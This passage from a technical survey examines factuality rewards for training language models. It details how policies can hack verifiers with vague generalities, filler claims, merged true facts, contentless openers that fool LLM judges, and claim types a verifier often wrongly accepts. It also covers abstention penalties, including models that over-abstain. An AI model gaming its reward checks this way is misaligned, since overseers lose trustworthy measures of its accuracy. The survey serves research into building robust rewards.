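Without Core, GPT-2's obvious facts outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies by 28 points. With Core, the ordinary biographies scored higher, and their score fell by only about four points. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in clean answers and then appended sentences from the two tuned models. As they added sentences, the corrupted text's plain FActScore rose until it exceeded the clean original's, which never happened with Core.

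These tests measure how well Core resists tricks aimed at ordinary precision. Nobody has trained a policy against Core itself, but its formulas leave two ways to game it. First, the score is still a precision, so it still rewards saying little. Second, the weight measures surprise, not relevance, so a detailed fact about immigration law would get a high weight because it is very unlikely given only that Leon Wildes is a person. Jiang and colleagues describe an extra relevance check that gives claims from irrelevant sentences a weight of zero. Even with this check, answer C would probably keep its two claims about the lawyer and still score 100%.

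### Weighting claims inside a training reward

The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, put a similar idea into training. Baichuan-M3 is a Chinese medical language model with 235 billion parameters. Its main reward, R_task, is the share of a weighted list of clinical criteria that an answer meets. The simplest way to add factuality is to subtract the share of unsupported claims, but the team notes that a model can exploit this in two familiar ways, by diluting its errors with filler or by writing less. The final reward has three defences:

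- A program groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so paraphrases don't count twice.
- Each remaining claim c gets a salience weight w(c), its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is R_fact = −(total weight of the refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims).
- A factor λ scales the penalty according to the task reward, so that R = R_task + λ · R_fact. It is below 0.01 when R_task is 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95.

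The scaling lets the model learn medicine before the reward penalizes its errors. In an ablation from an earlier checkpoint, training on the task reward alone reached about 0.68 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. A fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but greatly lowered the HealthBench score, and this drop measures the second exploit. The new reward lowered the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the score at about 0.665. In the final model, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell by 1.1 points.

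The team didn't measure dilution, and the formula only partly prevents it. Grouping removes paraphrases, but 20 different true claims form 20 groups. If all weights are equal, an answer with 2 unsupported claims out of 20 has a penalty of 0.10, and adding 20 true claims on any subject cuts it to 0.05. A fixed deduction per claim, which a later section covers, would penalize such filler directly.

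The salience weight doesn't help, because it compares each claim with the answer's own sentences, not with the question. A filler claim that has a sentence to itself gets a weight close to 1. An error buried in a long sentence about something else gets a lower weight because it is less similar to that sentence. If the two unsupported claims had a weight of 0.6 and the other 18 had 0.9, the penalty would drop from 0.10 to 0.07 without any change in the facts. A policy could learn to hide its riskiest details this way, though nobody has reported one that does. The ablation changed all three defences together, so it can't show whether the weights helped.

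The factor λ can also make a better medical answer score worse. If 30% of an answer's weighted claims are unsupported, its final reward is about 0.75 when its task reward is 0.75 but only 0.70 when its task reward is 0.85. By the formula, this reversal can occur only when the unsupported share is above 8%. Without the factuality reward, the model's average share was 8.3%, so its less accurate answers would have been above that threshold.

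The Baichuan team also reports that its previous model was trained on a fixed checklist of clinical criteria that depended only on the question. The policy learned to satisfy them with long-winded text, defensive templates and invented details, though the team gives no figures. Baichuan-M3 therefore adds criteria based on the policy's own answers. A language model looks for flaws in high-scoring answers and drafts new criteria, which medical experts approve. A criterion enters training only if many answers violate it, and is removed once almost none do. The checklist therefore changes during training, but each new criterion is added only after the policy has already found the weakness it addresses.

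## Errors in extracting, searching for and judging claims

Nearly all of these rewards, including those that use checklists or weights, rely on a verifier's verdicts. The verifier can make mistakes when it extracts claims, searches for evidence or judges the claims. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking in reinforcement learning, found that random errors mostly slow learning down. But errors that a policy can learn to trigger can halt progress or ruin the model, sometimes even when they are rare at first, because training reinforces every answer that benefits from them.

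### Statements that yield no claim

VeriScore ignores sentences that contain nothing verifiable, such as "Architecture is always marvelous", an example from *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025). The guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) also exclude most sentences that only introduce or sum up others, and statements saying that the model can't answer.

A policy can exploit these exclusions by making its doubtful claims vague. Answer A, the lawyer's biography, has 14 true and 6 false claims. Suppose the policy replaces each false claim with a generality, so that "won a landmark appeal in 1974" becomes "made important contributions to the law". The extractor skips the generalities, so precision rises from 0.70 to 1.00 and F1 at 20 rises from 0.70 to 0.82. Deleting the false claims would raise the scores just as much, but the vague version stays long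 and fluent, which may help it with a relevance judge that compares whole answers without checking facts.

Vague claims are sometimes still scored. Of the VeriFastScore claims that Rajendhran and colleagues checked by hand, about 10% were unverifiable, mostly because the answer had left out a name or a date. Such claims still go to the search step, where they can fail. But Tong Chen and colleagues' model drifted toward high-level statements when trained with VeriScore, which suggests that vagueness raises the reward on balance. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) measures vagueness separately by having a language model judge from a claim's wording alone whether anyone could verify it.

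A scoring method needs a separate rule for answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues give these answers a precision of zero. When they left them out of the average instead, precision on everyday requests rose from 0.10 to 0.78 for one model that had learned to reply in a word or two.

Splitting one fact into many claims, as in the sentence about Aaron Kwok, can also hide errors. An answer with three false claims and seven supported claims that all express one fact has a precision of 0.70, but it would have 0.25 if the fact were counted once. A policy could learn to write sentences that split into many supported claims, though these studies don't report one that did.

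### True claims that add up to a false answer

Checking claims one at a time misses errors in how they fit together. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave language models Wikipedia passages and asked for biographies of people who share their names with others. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, but it describes a person who never existed.

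An alternative metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would think are about the same person, matches each group to a single Wikipedia page and checks every claim in the group against that page. Human annotators scored 100 biographies by each of three models with both metrics. The last two columns show how many people a reader would think a text describes and how many its claims are actually about.

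| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-chat, 13 billion parameters | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at separating facts about different people with the same name. A reward based on FActScore would therefore favour copying. The test deliberately used ambiguous names and the models are old, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models. FActScore still misses answers that mix up people, though, because it checks each claim without considering the others.

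The order of true statements can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests this by splitting summaries of books and television episodes into events and having a language model retell them in a different order. In one example, the retelling suggests that a woman's outing with another man provoked her partner's violence, when the violence had come first. FActScore ranked the accurate version above the misleading one about 50% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, reading each text as a whole, did so 64% of the time. Binary RAR also reads the whole answer, so it could detect a merged biography if the retrieved passages covered both men, but these results suggest that reading the whole text only partly solves the problem.

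### What an uncheckable claim earns

When the search finds nothing about a claim, the claim fails under a support rule like VeriScore's and passes under a contradiction rule like Binary RAR's. Let p be the chance that a claim is true and d the chance that the retrieved evidence settles it either way. If the judge makes no mistakes, the claim passes with probability

- support rule: p · d
- contradiction rule: 1 − (1 − p) · d

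The table applies both formulas to three claims that a model might add to the lawyer's biography.

| Claim | p | d | Support rule | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-documented fact, of which the model is fairly sure | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| An obscure fact, of which the model is almost certain | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| An invented detail on an obscure matter | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

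The support rule blocks the invented detail, but it also makes a guess about a famous case with a 70% chance of being right worth more than three times as much as an obscure fact the model knows. Training on this rule therefore pushes the model toward facts that many web pages repeat. The contradiction rule lets the model share obscure knowledge, but it accepts an invented detail more often than the well-documented fact.

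The harm also depends on how the reward combines the verdicts. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims pass and the policy adds one that the search can't settle, the share of passing claims falls from 0.80 to 0.73 under the support rule and rises to 0.82 under the contradiction rule. Binary RAR isn't based on a share, so its reward stays the same and gives the policy no incentive to add or remove invented claims. This fits the results of Tong Chen and colleagues, whose model made far fewer false claims with Binary RAR but added statements that were less relevant when rewarded for the share of uncontradicted claims.

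They also argue for penalizing only contradictions. If a search returns only irrelevant pages, no answer is contradicted, so every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the failed search. A rule that rewarded support would favor any answer that happened to match a snippet. But they collected their pages by searching for an existing answer to each prompt, so the pages are less likely to cover details missing from that answer, and an invented detail of that kind has a good chance of passing.

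A verifier can have a separate verdict for missing evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that generates encyclopedia articles from a language model's knowledge, uses "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". Its prompt includes a strict rule and three worked examples because a judge without them tends to treat missing evidence as refutation. A rule meant to penalize only contradicted claims can therefore end up penalizing unsupported claims too.

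A reward could also give half credit for "insufficient". The three claims in the table would then receive 0.68, 0.59 and 0.41 on average, so the invented claim would rank last and the obscure fact would still get some credit. But if the reward averages over claims, adding an invented claim that receives 0.41 would still raise the score of any answer whose average is below 0.41.

### Judges that accept empty replies

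Text with no content can also get high scores in the judging step. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six metrics that rate how well a summary agrees with its source. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and submitted the phrase "the document discusses" as a whole summary. On four of the metrics, this scored more than 0.2 points higher, on average, than the real summaries. Appending such a phrase to a real summary added 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error.

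The phrases hardly affected GPT-4o-mini when it was prompted to act as a judge, but it tended to rely on its own knowledge. When the source contradicted well-known facts, the model rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

Language-model judges have since shown a similar flaw. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed it when a policy in training collapsed into writing only openers such as "Solution". Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these replies as correct even though it compared each one with a reference answer. They then tested a range of judges on ten replies with no content, including a colon and a blank space. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted 66% of these replies on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4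 under 1%. Fine-tuning judges on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers cut the rate to nearly zero.

The better judges of 2025 resisted these replies on this dataset, but a policy keeps trying new replies during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on mathematics problems in which 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

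Claim extraction blocks the crudest version of this exploit, the empty reply, which has no supported claims and so scores zero on the three-part reward's smoothed precision. But an empty reply passes a whole-answer contradiction check, even with a perfect judge, because it contradicts nothing.

Mistakes on real claims are subtler. In the VeriFastScore check, wrong verdicts often occurred when the evidence only partly matched the claim, for example because it described a similar person or a different period.

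### How training selects for a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's accuracy on the starting model's answers overstates its accuracy after training. Suppose the model gives 100 one-claim answers about little-known lawyers. Eighty state a date and 20 state a connection, such as "worked closely with" a famous judge. Half of each kind are true. The verifier accepts every true claim and 5% of the false dates (2 of 40). It also accepts 60% of the false connections (6 of 10), because the two people's names often appear on the same page. It always gives the same verdict on the same claim.

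If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by 7.4 relative to the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the probability of a rejected answer also approaches zero.

| Per 100 answers | Before training | β = 0.5 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50.0 | 78.5 | 86.2 |
| False but accepted | 8.0 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
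| False and rejected | 42.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Answers that state a connection | 20.0 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| Verdicts that are right | 92.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

Training makes the model more truthful, but it removes only the errors that the verifier catches. Before training, the verifier accepted 16% of the false answers. After training with β near zero, it accepts all the false answers that remain, and three quarters of these state connections. The average reward is then 1, the maximum, though one answer in seven is false.

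The ratio of true answers to wrongly accepted ones stays at 50 to 8 throughout, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) call this a filter in *Wrong the Same Way* and show that actual training departs from it because prompts share the model's parameters. If the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many prompts, training on each of them pushes the model toward that answer, while training on each prompt where the verifier rejects it pushes the model away from it.

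They tested this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits, whose answer probabilities they could compute exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer on each of 64 prompts, so its error rate stayed fixed while they varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt, and about 16% when it accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt. The 16% is an average of ten runs, which ranged from 2% to 56%, and the size of the training steps also affected the result. Still, accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors.

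For factuality rewards, this suggests that a misleading snippet about one lawyer matters less than a type of false claim that the verifier often accepts for any lawyer. In the example, a wrong guess passes 5% of the time if it is a date and 60% of the time if it is a connection, so a policy that learns to guess connections can do so for anyone it knows little about. If all 100 answers stated connections and half were still true, the verifier would accept 50 true answers and 30 false ones. Removing the rejected answers would leave a model that is right 62.5% of the time instead of 86%, with the same perfect reward.

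### How far reward and truth diverge

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where, unlike with biographies, the true reward can be computed. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and a program determines exactly which features of the request decided the outcome. One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize unnecessary ones. Over 150 training steps, the model learned to cite more features, up to eight where three mattered. The faulty reward ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

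The extra features resemble filler claims, which also go unpenalized under a reward that doesn't check relevance. A verifier that flipped its reading of the features at random only weakened the learning signal. The size of the damage varied across setups, but its direction was the same in all ten replication runs.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on open-ended medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to satisfy lists of criteria, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training verifier. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but did not influence training. The table shows wrongly accepted criteria as a share of all verdicts before training and, during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected.

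| Training verifier | Wrongly accepted before training, medical | Wrongly accepted before training, science | New credits rejected by panel, medical | New credits rejected by panel, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

The two measures have different denominators, which explains part of the jump between them but not the rise during training. By the end, about two thirds of the credit the medical model gained from GPT-4o-mini would not have come from any panel member. On HealthBench, which used neither the training verifier nor the panel, that model's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

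Most of the wrongly credited criteria involved kinds of mistakes that a claim verifier could also make. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the verifier assumed something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or something that only matched the topic.

A stronger verifier also didn't make the reward good. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when judging by the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when judging freely. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, so the policy could lengthen its answers with little risk of losing reward. Each configuration was trained only once. The panel was made up of language models, though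 it agreed with human experts about as often as experts agree with each other.

### Which defences help

A designer can look for exploitable errors before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test answers of known quality and measured how often each faulty verifier preferred the worse of two. The verifier that ignored superfluous features preferred the worse answer 21% of the time. A verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped at random did so 31% of the time but caused less harm, so a designer also has to record whether a verifier tends to score answers too generously. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a search for answers that one verifier accepts and a stricter one rejects. Both methods find only the exploits that the test answers contain, and a policy in training can produce others.

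Evaluating with a different verifier catches exploits that depend on one judge's quirks. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained models on mathematics and used GPT-4o to rescore 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the reward from a small fine-tuned verifier diverged from GPT-4o's scores, which later dropped steeply. But a second verifier doesn't help when it shares the first one's weakness. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, yet the mix of error types was nearly the same. Any two verifiers that check claims one at a time will both accept the merged biography of Dick Hanley, however strong their language models are. The evaluator should therefore use a different method as well as a different model.

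Combining several judges has the same limit. If three judges each accept a false claim 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority accepts it 10.4% of the time and all three accept it 0.8% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, both figures stay at 20%. Real judges share many of their mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent ones. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting didn't reliably stop contentless replies. Requiring unanimity would reject more false claims, but also more true ones, which would add to the support rule's bias against obscure facts.

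Human audits can find errors that all the models share, provided that the auditors sample answers from the current policy. The share of accepted claims that are false is a better measure to track than the verifier's overall accuracy. In the example of the 100 answers, selection alone lowered accuracy from 92% to 86% but left that share at 14%. A clear rise in the share therefore suggests that the policy has learned to produce the verifier's mistakes, although the share can also drift when training changes how often each prompt yields an accepted answer. With 100 accepted claims and a true share of 14%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a small audit would miss a slow increase.

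## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Better verifiers catch more false claims, but a model that hasn't learned where the little-known lawyer studied must still either guess or abstain. The rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention determine which choice gives the higher average reward. Researchers have studied this choice mostly on short questions with a gold answer, where grading is simple and an abstention is easy to recognize.

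### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. On any such test, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the test-taker is. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries, while "I don't know" never earns a point. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods by such scores, so a method that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions doesn't raise scores on most benchmarks, and lowers them if it also replaces a few correct guesses.

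*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the same team, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. When the prompt explained that only correct answers would earn credit and advised guessing, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score without that prompt came from abstaining, not from knowing less.

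Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward amounts to taking this exam many thousands of times, and each round makes abstaining rarer.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention a. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. Answering pays more than abstaining when

p − λ(1 − p) > a, that is, when p > (λ + a) / (1 + λ)

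The right-hand side is the answering threshold. When λ and a are both 0, the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making. The idea is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of λ for wrong answers, with no credit for abstaining, sets the same threshold for answering as a credit of λ/(1 + λ) with no penalty. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to a credit of 0.75. For rewards on any other scale, the threshold is (abstain − wrong) / (correct − wrong).

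| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 (TruthRL) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under KnowRL's scores, a model that is 60% sure of its answer gets 0.8 on average by answering and 1 by refusing. The same rule applies to single facts in a long answer, where leaving a fact out is a form of abstaining. Kang and colleagues scored a correct fact +2 and a wrong one −3, so a fact was worth including if its chance of being right was above 0.6.

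Binary RAR has a threshold of 1. The reward for abstaining is 1, while the expected reward for answering is p if the retrieved documents expose every error, and at most 1 if they miss some. The reward alone therefore never favours answering. Only the KL penalty works against abstention, and it is weak at the settings used. If the model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question (p = 0.9) but can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of abstaining by exp((1 − p)/β), which is e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.001. A model trained to that optimum would abstain on almost every such question. The trained Qwen3-8B was far from it, since it still answered many PopQA questions wrongly. Training was short, and its prompts were everyday requests, which the starting model probably seldom declined, so there were few abstentions to reinforce.

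### What the ternary reward changed

TruthRL's ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1 sets the threshold at 0.5. In the two-answer example at the start, this reward moved the model from a wrong answer toward an abstention. In a larger group of n answers, of which C are correct and W are wrong, the mean reward is (C − W)/n. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive when W > C and negative when W < C. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, the advantage is positive when λW > C. The threshold therefore takes effect through sampling, without the model having to state its confidence.

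*TruthRL* trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. R-Tuning, a supervised method, trains the model on gold answers but replaces them with "I don't know" for questions the original model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Correct, CRAG with retrieved pages | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, average of four sets without retrieval | Wrong | Abstained |
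|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| RL, ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

With retrieval, the ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half and raised accuracy by 7.8 points. The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy even more, so the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, which probably made the model better at using the retrieved pages. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the ternary reward produced 3.7 points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. If the model had guessed on its extra abstentions as the right-or-wrong model did, it would have been right on roughly 16% of them, far below the 50% threshold.

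Without retrieval, the model had no new source of facts, and accuracy fell by about a point. R-Tuning abstained almost as often but answered only 19.9% of questions correctly, so the ternary reward made the model much better at abstaining on the questions it would have gotten wrong. The results on CRAG were also similar under three language-model judges, with hallucination rates between 18.2% and 20.2%.

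The model did not always follow the threshold. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, it answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% incorrectly without retrieval. It was right on about a third of the questions it answered, and would have scored higher by declining them all.

### Where to give credit for abstaining

*TruthRL* also varied the reward for abstaining. The last two columns of the table give each model's score as correct minus wrong answers, first with no credit for abstaining and then with half a point per abstention.

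| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no credit | Score, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The paper concludes that a neutral reward strikes the best balance, but its main score uses the same +1, 0 and −1 as that reward. If a user values "I don't know" at half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 for abstaining is better. The best reward therefore depends on how much users value an abstention, which experiments on the reward can't determine.

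A designer could instead reward abstaining only when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In one variant of TruthRL, a question counts as beyond the model's knowledge if all 256 attempts before training were wrong. Abstaining on such a question earns +1 and any other response −1. Adding this rule to the right-or-wrong reward lowered the average hallucination rate with retrieval from 47.7% to 38.3%. Adding it to the ternary reward left hallucinations almost unchanged (18.8% and 18.9%) and lowered the score from 25.6 to 23.2. The team's explanation, which it did not test separately, is that the labels are fixed before training while the model's knowledge keeps changing.

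*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains a model that searches for answers and sets a separate abstention credit for each question. It estimates the model's chance of answering correctly from a checkpoint trained without abstention, and the basic credit is one minus that chance. Abstaining therefore earns 0.2 on a question that the model gets right 80% of the time. If answering earns p on average, it beats abstaining by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The margin is the same under TruthRL's reward, so the basic credit alone does not change the average incentive to answer. The method differs in using a "courage" factor that scales the confidence estimate and a penalty that adapts from batch to batch to prevent collapse.

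### Whether trained models follow the threshold

The derivation treats each question as a separate decision. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with an added "I don't know" option. They trained two small models with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and four different rewards for abstaining. Before this training, and without the "I don't know" option, the Granite model (2 billion parameters) got 46.8% right and the Qwen3 model (4 billion) got 67.5%.

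| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen3: correct | Qwen3: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 0 | 60.6 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 16 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 41 |

Granite's abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% as the threshold passed its average accuracy, and then it stopped answering altogether. Qwen3 was more accurate and still answered most questions at a threshold of 0.65. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences would mean little, but the differences here are large.

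*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a similar pattern on problems with numerical answers. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 70% right before training, which makes the critical penalty, p/(1 − p), 2.34. Below that penalty, the model kept answering, even on most problems where its own success rate was under the threshold. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight earlier attempts, and on 1% of the rest. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. In these small models, the penalty affected how willing the model was to answer overall more than which questions it chose to answer.

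A model that rarely abstains before reinforcement learning may never learn to. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training, too rarely for the reward to reinforce. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain beforehand, using supervised training in which they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, this training didn't teach the model when to abstain. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong, and count it as halving the errors. The model trained without the supervised step is a stronger baseline, with 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that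 model, the one that abstained lost 31 points of correct answers to avoid 8 points of wrong ones. Under this reward, answering is better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%, so most of those abstentions were mistakes.

### One model for each penalty

A fixed penalty suits only users who share its threshold. A model trained with a threshold of 0.5 answers too readily for someone checking a drug dose and abstains too often for someone who wants ideas to look up. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) address this by training a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table shows three of their five models, all trained from Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics problems. The last two columns give the score per 100 problems when each wrong answer loses 1 or 10 points.

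| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Points, errors cost 1 | Points, errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered correct answers by only one point. A penalty of 10 lowered correct answers by about 26 points and errors by less than 9, which is worthwhile only if an error is much worse than a missing answer. Three of the five models scored best of all at the penalty they were trained with, and the other two scored close to the models trained at neighbouring penalties. The ordering was clearer on logic puzzles, though the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything.

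Models can also be chained so that the most cautious one answers first and, if it abstains, the question goes to the next. On the mathematics problems, a chain from penalty 10 down to 0 got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per question. But the last model never abstains, so the chain got 10.0% wrong, nearly as many as the penalty-0 model alone. Without the last model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered.

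### One model that is told the penalty

It would be simpler to state the penalty in the prompt and let one model adjust. Kalai and colleagues propose this for benchmarks, with each question stating the required confidence t and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is high.

Existing models respond unevenly to stated penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models from 2025 that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. The results may differ because SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, while Mohamadi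 and colleagues mainly tested school mathematics. Even on SimpleQA, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi and colleagues first trained one model on randomly chosen penalties stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, produced a model whose hallucination rate didn't change with the target.

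*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes that earlier failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with two wrong answers and two abstentions, the normalized advantages are −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty keeps some effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

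RLEC drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does. Without it, prompts with high targets dominate training, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. At t = 0.9 and b = 1, the rewards become 0.1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −0.9 for a wrong answer, and the threshold stays at 0.9. During training, b rises from 0 to 1, so the signal is strong early on and the updates are stable later. With b fixed at 0, abstention rates fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model didn't learn to distinguish the targets.

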